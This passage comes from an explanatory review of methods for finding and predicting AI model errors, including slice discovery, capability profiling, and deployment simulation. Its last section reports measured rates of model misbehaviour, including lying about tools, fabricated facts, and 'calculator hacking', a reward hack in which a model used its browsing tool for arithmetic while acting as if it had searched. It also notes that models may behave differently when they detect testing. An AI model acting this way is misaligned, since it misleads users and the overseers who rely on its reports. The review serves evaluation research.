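The students' descriptions were no more accurate for the clearest slices. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs from a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on these two methods. Three students saw each slice. All three described the same group for only 25% of the slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

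Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explain how a clear slice can mislead. Suppose a dataset contains 200 photographs of zebras with people, and a model gets 180 of them right. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 20. These all show zebras with people, and the model's accuracy on them is 0%, so the evaluator concludes that people in the picture confuse the model, even though it gets 90% of such photographs right.

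### Checking a named hypothesis

The evaluator can avoid this mistake by finding every held-out input that fits the description, including those the model got right. A keyword search rarely finds them all. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that searching hotel reviews for the word "location" found only 6% of those about location. A longer list of phrases, which they wrote after reading 30% of the relevant reviews, found 65%.

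SemSlicer uses language models to group inputs into slices. The evaluator enters a criterion such as "location", a strong model labels eight examples, and a cheaper model then decides whether each input fits the criterion. For a set of 6,000 online comments, this costs about $1.70 per slice. SemSlicer's developers estimate that paying people to do the same work would cost $432.

SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices whose members were already known. The models under test did significantly worse on seven of these slices, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm, even though its choice of inputs was often imperfect. Its *F1 score*, which reaches 100% only if the tool picks every matching input and no others, averaged 71.6% and was 29.8% for comments about men.

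Wrongly included inputs tend to make a model's accuracy on a weak slice look closer to its overall accuracy. For example, a model that detects abusive comments was 93.5% accurate overall. On comments about Black people, it was 75.0% accurate when human annotators identified those comments and 79.0% accurate when SemSlicer did. A gap that large is still visible despite some mislabelling, but a gap of a few points might not be.

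*GH-ESD* (2025) adds a check for cases where inputs fit a description to different degrees. If darkness causes a model's errors, the model should make more errors on darker photographs. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the rank correlation between how well inputs fit the description and how often the model fails is at least 0.5 and statistically significant. Chance errors on a few borderline photographs are less likely to produce a false positive in this test than in a simple comparison of error rates.

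### Slices that look bad by luck

A slice can also have a high error rate by chance, even if the evaluator has included every matching input. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of inputs, completely at random. A slice of 50 would then contain 2.5 errors on average, but some slices will contain many more:

| Errors in a slice of 50 | Chance for one slice chosen in advance | Expected number among 1,000 slices |
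|---|---|---|
| 6 or more (12%) | 0.038 | 38 |
| 8 or more (16%) | 0.0032 | 3.2 |
| 10 or more (20%) | 0.00016 | 0.16 |

Luck would be a very poor explanation for 10 errors in a slice the evaluator had named in advance. It becomes quite plausible if they searched 1,000 slices and picked the worst, because they could expect 0.16 slices with at least that many errors by chance. For eight or more errors, they should expect about three such slices.

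Even a small search can cover more than a thousand slices. Ten yes-or-no properties, taken up to three at a time, define 1,160 slices, such as "portable machine, child, not taken at night". Many of these slices overlap, which doesn't change the expected number that look bad by chance but makes them appear together, so five similar bad slices may all come from one coincidence.

Clustering methods don't give the evaluator a number of candidate slices to use when correcting for multiple comparisons. Domino also uses the model's errors to form its groups, so a high error rate in one of them isn't independent evidence that the weakness is real.

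A slice can look bad by luck, so the evaluator should test it on fresh data. Suppose they collect another 50 inputs that match the slice and confirm it if the model gets at least six wrong. This test would confirm a slice with a true error rate of 20% about 95% of the time. It would confirm a slice that only looked bad by luck, with a true rate of 5%, about 4% of the time. The evaluator should also report the error rate on the fresh inputs, because they chose the slice for its high original rate.

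### Searching with statistical tests

For data in tables, such as loan applications, a computer can search combinations of the recorded properties. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) divides the data into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for slices, testing them, and evaluating the results. It searches for slices where the model's AUROC differs most from its overall AUROC. To save time, it calculates the lowest AUROC that any part of a slice could have, and skips all narrower versions of the slice if that AUROC isn't low enough to make the list of worst slices.

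The program then tests each slice that the search returns on the third part of the data. It draws 1,000 random groups with the same size and balance of classes as the slice, and counts how many do at least as badly. It then applies a correction that limits the expected share of false slices among those it reports, by default to 5%, even if the slices overlap. Because the search did not use these data, the correction only has to account for the slices that the search returned, not the thousands it examined.

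*Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for slices where a model is unusually uncertain. It measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each input and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Larger sets mean more uncertainty. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, so the rate may be lower within a particular slice. The guarantee also doesn't show that the slice will look just as uncertain on new data.

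*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applied similar checks to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of properties that a question might have, such as being long. It shuffles each property's yes and no labels among the questions to measure how large a difference in error rates can arise by chance. It then tests the properties with clearly larger differences on a second set of questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

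In one test, the model had to find a project's code in a document full of tables. It got 65% of questions wrong when finding the code took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and four others that mostly described the same problem in different words. It also confirmed that the model did better when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

An ordinary search tool found groups with high error rates on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. Neither JANUS nor any of the standard tests that the researchers tried confirmed any pattern on either benchmark.

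The researchers then shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, depending on the dataset. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple testing, did so in about 1.5% of trials when combined with the same check on fresh questions. It also confirmed the same six patterns in the table task, so the random labels brought no advantage over an established method.

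### Weak slices that the search misses

Strict tests are more likely to miss a real weakness. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which the model failed on 40% of ordinary questions and 50% of those with a certain property. With sample sizes like theirs, between 115 and 160 questions, JANUS confirmed the difference in less than 4% of simulations. It reached an 80% confirmation rate only when the difference was 36 to 47 percentage points. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses there.

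An evaluator who names one hypothesis in advance relies far less on luck. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, about 390 questions with the property and 390 without it give an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference. This is a good reason to start with slices suggested by the training data and leave the open-ended search for later.

To find out how much slice discovery misses, researchers need a model whose weak points they already know. Plumb and colleagues made such models by training them on wrong labels for certain kinds of image. They first used artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they could check that the model had no other weaknesses, and then photographs. The table shows the average share of the planted weaknesses that each method found:

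| Method | Artificial images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The results were worse on photographs, even though the researchers defined success more leniently there. All four methods found a smaller share of a model's weaknesses when it had several, partly because they tended to merge two weaknesses into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined weaknesses, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras. The results also depended heavily on the methods' settings, which Plumb and colleagues could tune on models with known weaknesses. An evaluator of a real model can't do that.

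PlaneSpot, which the same researchers developed, came first in this test. It came last of four methods in Yu and colleagues' comparison, and students in Johnson and colleagues' study formed more correct hypotheses with Domino than with PlaneSpot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Domino's embedding may partly explain these results, because it comes from CLIP, which learned from photographs much like those in the later tests and very unlike drawings of squares. Since the ranking changes between tests, an evaluator gains more from running two or three methods and checking every result than from looking for the best method.

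### Inputs that the held-out set doesn't contain

None of these methods can find a slice that has no examples in the held-out set. If one in 10,000 real inputs is of a certain kind, a random held-out set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The evaluator would need 500,000 inputs to expect 50 of that kind, which is enough for the calculations above.

A larger held-out set doesn't help if it has the same gaps as the training data. This is common because developers often make the held-out set by splitting off part of the data they collected for training. If all the X-rays came from hospitals without portable machines, the model could fail on every portable X-ray and no search of the held-out set would reveal it. Labelling mistakes shared by both parts also hide errors. If annotators overlooked the same kind of faint fracture in both, the model's failures to detect those fractures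 would count as correct answers.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give people a false sense of security about failures it doesn't catch. If the held-out set lacks a slice, someone has to suspect that slice from the training data or from knowing where the model will be used, and then collect inputs for it.

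## Profiling a trained model's abilities to predict its errors on new tasks

A company that wants to use a model for a new task, such as checking insurance claims, may have no marked examples of that task in which to look for error slices. *Capability profiling* tries to predict the model's errors without them. The evaluator rates how much of each general ability, such as logical reasoning or medical knowledge, the task requires, and compares these ratings with the levels the model has shown on other tasks.

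### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as finding relevant information, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

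The other two scales, atypicality and volume, cover further sources of difficulty. A question is atypical if similar questions are unlikely to have appeared online or in textbooks. Volume measures how long a competent person would need to answer it. A question with ten easy sums takes longer than a question with one and gives more chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

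Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A rubric describes every level and gives three example questions for it. Suppose Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question "Where will Sally look for her marble?" might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They also recorded each question's *unguessability*, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

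The ratings can show that a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also depends considerably on nearly all the other abilities, so an evaluator can't conclude from a low score that logic is the model's weak point.

### From success curves to a profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, the evaluator follows four steps:

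1. Run the model on all the questions and mark its answers.
2. Sort the questions by their level on this scale, keeping only those with no higher rating on any other scale. This stops a question that needs basic biology and very hard logic from counting as a failure of biology.
3. Work out the share of correct answers at each level, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

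The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(k\,(a - d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the demand, $a$ the ability, $k$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. It would therefore get about half of the questions right at level 4.3, and more at lower levels.

Unlike an average score, the model's ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. The model got 62% of the natural science questions right. If someone repeated the hardest ones hundreds of times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

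The 18 abilities make up the model's *capability profile*. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models were clearly better at logic, quantitative problems, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last ability.

### Comparing a task with a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to calculate a child's dose of a drug from a long patient record. The figures here are invented:

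| Scale | Task's demand | Model's ability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding details in a text | 3 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 4 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 3.5 | +3.5 |

The average margin is positive, but skill at understanding other people doesn't make up for not knowing how to dose the drug. If $k$ is 1.5 on the knowledge scale, the formula gives a 16% chance of success. The evaluator would predict that the model will usually fail because it lacks medical knowledge.

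The hospital could also use the profile to reduce errors, by putting the dosing rule in the prompt. The demand for medical knowledge might then fall to 2. The model's abilities would then exceed every demand, and it would be more likely to succeed than fail.

### How well the ratings predict success

Comparing margins by eye doesn't show how several small shortfalls add up. So Zhou and colleagues trained an *assessor* for each model, a second model that predicts whether the first will succeed on a given input. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its only inputs were the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability of each question.

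They compared it with two assessors that used the question itself. One was a random forest that received an embedding of the question, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the full text. All three had to predict success on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of their training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

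| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A forecast based only on a model's average accuracy would be the same for every question and score 0.5. On familiar tasks, the assessor using ratings did no better than the one using the full text, but it trained in four seconds on a laptop, while the full-text assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The assessor using ratings did better on unfamiliar material, where forecasts are most useful to an evaluator.

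This is probably because the other assessors partly learned which topics or phrasings go with errors, and these change from one benchmark to the next. On new benchmarks, the embedding assessor scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing. The probabilities from the demand ratings were also more accurate. They were off from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other assessors.

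However, the ratings worked less well for reasoning models. GPT-4o's AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think AUROC falls on unfamiliar material mainly because the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and, for the strongest models, also because too few questions are hard enough. Most leading models now reason before answering, so evaluators today should probably expect something closer to o1's 0.71 than to the average of 0.75.

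These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published study, still gives the number of profiled models as 15. It mentions GPT-5 as a reasoning model that improves on standard ones, but gives no figures for how predictable it is.

Microsoft also reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time. The 88% may not be the percentage of forecasts that were correct, because it also matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks in the preprint.

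### Who chooses the scales and who applies them

People chose the 18 scales by drawing on psychology and on earlier lists of human and machine abilities, and a different group might have chosen others. The exact list seems to matter little for prediction, since Zhou and colleagues did about as well with 11 broader scales or with only the six most informative ones.

It matters more if the list leaves out a cause of errors. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used similar ratings to predict how well AI agents would do in situations with other agents, but the ratings predicted little in several of those situations. The study suggests that the ratings may have missed what made them hard, or that something else strongly affected the agents' performance.

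The levels are also a matter of judgement, so level 4 in logic may not be as hard as level 4 in history. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes tying the levels to the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly. It starts from tests with known human results, such as the international school test PISA. The people who took these tests don't represent the world's population, so a language model helps adjust the results, which makes the levels depend less on human judgement and more on the model's estimates.

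ADeLe relies on GPT-4o to apply the rubrics. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each. The rank correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. The forecasts provide a second check, because ratings unrelated to difficulty could not have predicted which questions 15 models would get wrong.

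GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models, but Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable, with an AUROC of 0.87. So even if GPT-4o's ratings reflect what is hard for that model in particular, this can't explain much of the result.

### When models outgrow the questions

An evaluator can reuse the ratings for each new model but has to run the model on the questions to get its profile. Zhou and colleagues reduced this work with ADeLe-Light, a smaller set of questions that gave nearly the same profiles.

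A shortage of hard questions is more difficult to fix. Some of the models had abilities above 5, although the scale has no separate levels beyond that. These values come from extending the fitted curve, and the researchers limit the extension by adding an artificial point at level 20 where success is zero. For such a model, the profile gives a rough estimate of its abilities but can't show which very hard questions it will fail.

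*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) had the same limitation. None of its 19,535 questions reached level 5 on any scale, and only a small proportion reached level 4. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10 without changing the lower ratings, but using it would still require finding enough questions at those levels.

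### From abilities to propensities

A model can also fail at something it is able to do, for example because it is too cautious. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. More ability should never make success less likely, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

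One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless model would choose the $500 gamble and an overcautious one the certain $10, so the best choice requires a moderate attitude to risk. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to 3, the researchers place the acceptable band between −3 and 1.

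They replace the single curve with the product of a rising and a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\;\sigma\big(k(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(k(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's propensity, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band. $A$ is a constant that makes success certain in the middle of the band, and $k$ is larger for narrow bands. If the basic steepness is 1, their rule gives $k = 1.65$ for this band. The chance of making the best choice is then 100% at a risk aversion of −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If a task has no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula describes an ability.

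The researchers wrote rubrics for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to estimate the acceptable range for each question. The researchers then pushed models from six families towards either extreme of each propensity and tested them on questions easy enough that ability shouldn't matter.

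Propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with abilities predicted success better than either alone. Ordinary models probably differ less than models deliberately pushed to an extreme, so the gain may be smaller for a normal release. The tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge is the most obviously useful of the four, because it affects whether a model that lacks a fact will invent one.

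### Finding weak branches in a tree of skills

ADeLe uses the same general scales for every benchmark. Another approach is to work out the skills from the test questions themselves, which gives more specific descriptions of what a model is bad at. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question needs, without mentioning the question's particular content.
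2. Another model turns each description into an embedding.
3. A program divides the embeddings into clusters, divides each cluster again, and continues until every branch ends in a single question.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the skills below it.

The evaluator can then calculate a model's accuracy on each branch. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

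To decide which branches count as weak, the evaluator sets an accuracy threshold, say 60%, and tests whether the model's accuracy on each branch falls further below it than chance would explain. If a model gets 16 of 40 questions right, the test flags the branch, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. If it gets 4 of 10 right, its accuracy is also 40%, but the probability is 17%, so the test doesn't flag the branch.

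EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness only if all of its reasonably large sub-branches are also weak. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, EvalTree reports abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole. Older methods such as Skill-Slices and QualEval sort questions into a single layer of skills, which fixes the level of detail in advance.

Zeng and colleagues report that EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and completely than earlier methods, including QualEval. Because no one knows all of a real model's weaknesses, they measured completeness by simulating test results for a hypothetical model with known weaknesses. Training a real model on data generated for its weak areas improved its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics data.

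Unlike Domino, EvalTree groups questions without using the model's errors, so the grouping doesn't inflate any group's error rate. But it tests many branches without correcting for the number of tests, so an evaluator should check the branches that appear weak on new questions.

### Predicting errors on single inputs

A profile describes a kind of task, but a developer may also want to know whether a model will fail on the next input, in time to send that input to a person. One way is to train a second model on the first one's successes and failures. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) does this for image classifiers. Totakura and Chakraborty ran a classifier on held-out images, labelled each image 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and trained another network to predict these labels from the images alone. This second network needs no information about how the classifier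 works, and can predict whether the classifier will be right on a new image without running it.

The published results are not reliable enough to show how well this works. On one dataset, the classifier got 64.08% of the images right, so its accuracy on the 70% of images that the second network rates safest can be at most 64.08 ÷ 70, or 91.5%. The paper gives 92.5% for one version of the method, which is above that maximum. The assessor that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of questions works on the same principle, and it lost much of its accuracy on new benchmarks.

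A language model's own probabilities for the words of a question may also give a warning. McCoy and colleagues had found that language models do better on likely text. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, looked for signs of trouble at particular words. They used *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected a word or word piece $t_i$ is after the text before it:

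$$\text{surprisal}(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

If the model gave the word a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is 3 bits. The researchers combined surprisal with related measures, such as how uncertain the model was about what would come next. From these they predicted whether the model would misjudge if a phrase was literal or figurative. The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, on one dataset of idioms:

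| Model being predicted | Average word probability only | Surprisal and related measures | The same, with the idiom's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

The high scores for the smallest model are not impressive, because if a model gets 75% of sentences wrong, a predictor that flags all of them scores 86. For the larger models, surprisal clearly helped, especially when the predictor was given the idiom's location, but scores remained low on four of the five datasets. Even the simple predictors scored well on the fifth, which covers names that stand for something else, such as "Washington" for the US government.

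A *probe* predicts errors from the model's activations instead of its word probabilities. An evaluator records the activations after the model has read each question but before it answers, then trains a small classifier on them to distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Mi and colleagues cite Ashok and May's *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) among the studies that look inside a model in this way. Outsiders can't use probes or other activation-based methods on closed models.

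Much of what determines a reasoning model's answer happens after it reads the question. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) therefore let the model answer once and used its written reasoning to predict whether it would give the same answer again. They trained a copy of the reasoning model to make this prediction, using repeated runs on other questions. The trained forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. Its predictions can help a developer decide which answers to check, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

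### Concepts that interfere with each other

All of these single-input predictors need the input itself. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations of concepts a model will fail on before anyone writes a question that combines them.

A language model represents many concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap. The overlap between two concepts does little harm when only one is in use. When a question needs both, each can distort the other, and the model may fail to combine two concepts it handles well separately.

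Lu and colleagues measure this *compositional interference* by the angles between the directions. If a question needs a set $S$ of concepts with directions $a_i$, the interference is

$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\; j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at 90°, 0.25 at 60° and 0.43 at 30°, so a smaller angle predicts more errors.

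One of their tests used questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*:

1. Ask the model for each step separately: who wrote *1984*, and when George Orwell was born. Keep only the pairs where it gets both right, so that any later failure comes from combining them.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each question, and subtract the average for questions of the same kind. Otherwise the angle mostly reflects how similar the kinds of question are.
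3. Calculate the interference and rank the pairs by it.
4. Ask the combined questions to see whether the model fails more often on the pairs with high interference.

The correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855 for Llama 3.2 3B and similarly strong for two other models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted the questions into bins by interference and computed this correlation from each bin's accuracy, not from single questions. Binning averages out most of the chance variation. If accuracy fell steadily from 70% in the bin with the least interference to 50% in the bin with the most, the correlation would be −1 across bins but only about −0.12 across single questions.

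The researchers also trained very small models on a toy language of commands such as "jump twice". For models that had seen 4% or 8% of the possible commands, the correlation across individual commands was between −0.07 and −0.28. Interference is therefore more useful for choosing which groups of questions to test than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The method is useful for predicting errors in other languages. A developer who wants to know which facts a model will get wrong in Russian would normally have to translate all the questions first. Lu and colleagues instead compared the activations for each English question with the directions most typical of text in the other language. For Llama 3.2 3B, this predicted errors better than the overall error rate in every language they tested. A developer could start by translating the questions for which this comparison shows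 the most interference. The method failed for Chinese on Qwen2.5 14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't need to combine an English fact with another language.

The method still requires testing the model on some combined questions, because the researchers used the results on 10% of them to choose which layer of the network to measure. They also haven't tried it on reasoning models. Such a model could write down "George Orwell" before retrieving his birth year, which might avoid the interference, but Lu and colleagues suggest that interference could also build up over many steps.

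## Estimating how often the predicted failures will occur after release

A developer who has listed a model's weak points must still estimate how often each will cause a failure. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day, a failure in one reply per 100,000 happens 10,000 times a day, while a failure in one reply per billion happens about once. Tests made of prompts chosen to be difficult can't supply these rates, because ordinary users rarely send such prompts. For fairly common failures, the developer can have the new model answer a large random sample of realistic messages and count how often it fails. The rarest failures won't appear in a sample of any practical size, so the developer has to estimate their rates from indirect evidence.

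### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, call the counting approach *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
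3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each behaviour, and record the share of replies that the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

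Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and a model that can tell may behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

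Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed this use of their data, so the rates describe only part of what people do with the models. GPT-5 graded the replies for the 20 behaviours. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2, unlike those for GPT-5.4, were retrospective.

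### How good the forecasts were

A developer first wants to know whether each behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation-based forecasts with forecasts from difficult prompts, on which earlier models had failed. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation-based forecasts got the direction right 12 times (92%), and those from difficult prompts 7 times (54%).

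Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties. All three concerned extremist content, which the prompts had not drawn from any of the models, so they could not predict a direction of change. Without those cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. When small changes are included as well, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Simulation still did better in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin than in the headline percentages.

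OpenAI reports that, across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. The correlation for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts is about 0.88, based on the published figures. Using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

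The table shows some of these rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
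| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but the rate rose.

Overall, the simulation forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). If simulation had no advantage, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about two thirds of the time. The result depends heavily on a few behaviours. Compared with assuming no change, simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and best on lying about tools.

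An earlier version of the analysis was more favorable to simulation, with a p-value of 0.20. The researchers then found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simple baseline look worse than it was.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Selecting those behaviours afterwards favours simulation, because the previous rate is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

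### Calculator hacking

*Calculator hacking* is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not looking for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit could have alerted OpenAI before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

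Predicting the behaviour's rate was much harder. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Simulation had also predicted that the behaviour would be more than 80% less common than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran the simulation again after release, this time starting from real conversations with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4)$ for the actual rate, and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. The error then splits into two factors:

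$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} \;=\; \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \;\times\; \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}$$

The first factor compares simulated and real replies by the same model to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The second measures the effect of using conversations from the older model's users. If the factors are 1/2 and 3/2, they partly cancel, and the forecast is three quarters of the actual rate.

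The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the unrealistic simulation. With a perfectly realistic one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

They also found that rates often changed as much while one model was in use as between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this, but the finding suggests that developers should start from the most recent conversations available.

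### Simulating tools and comparing simulations

Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on websites and files that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

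The second model received the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have the extra information, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

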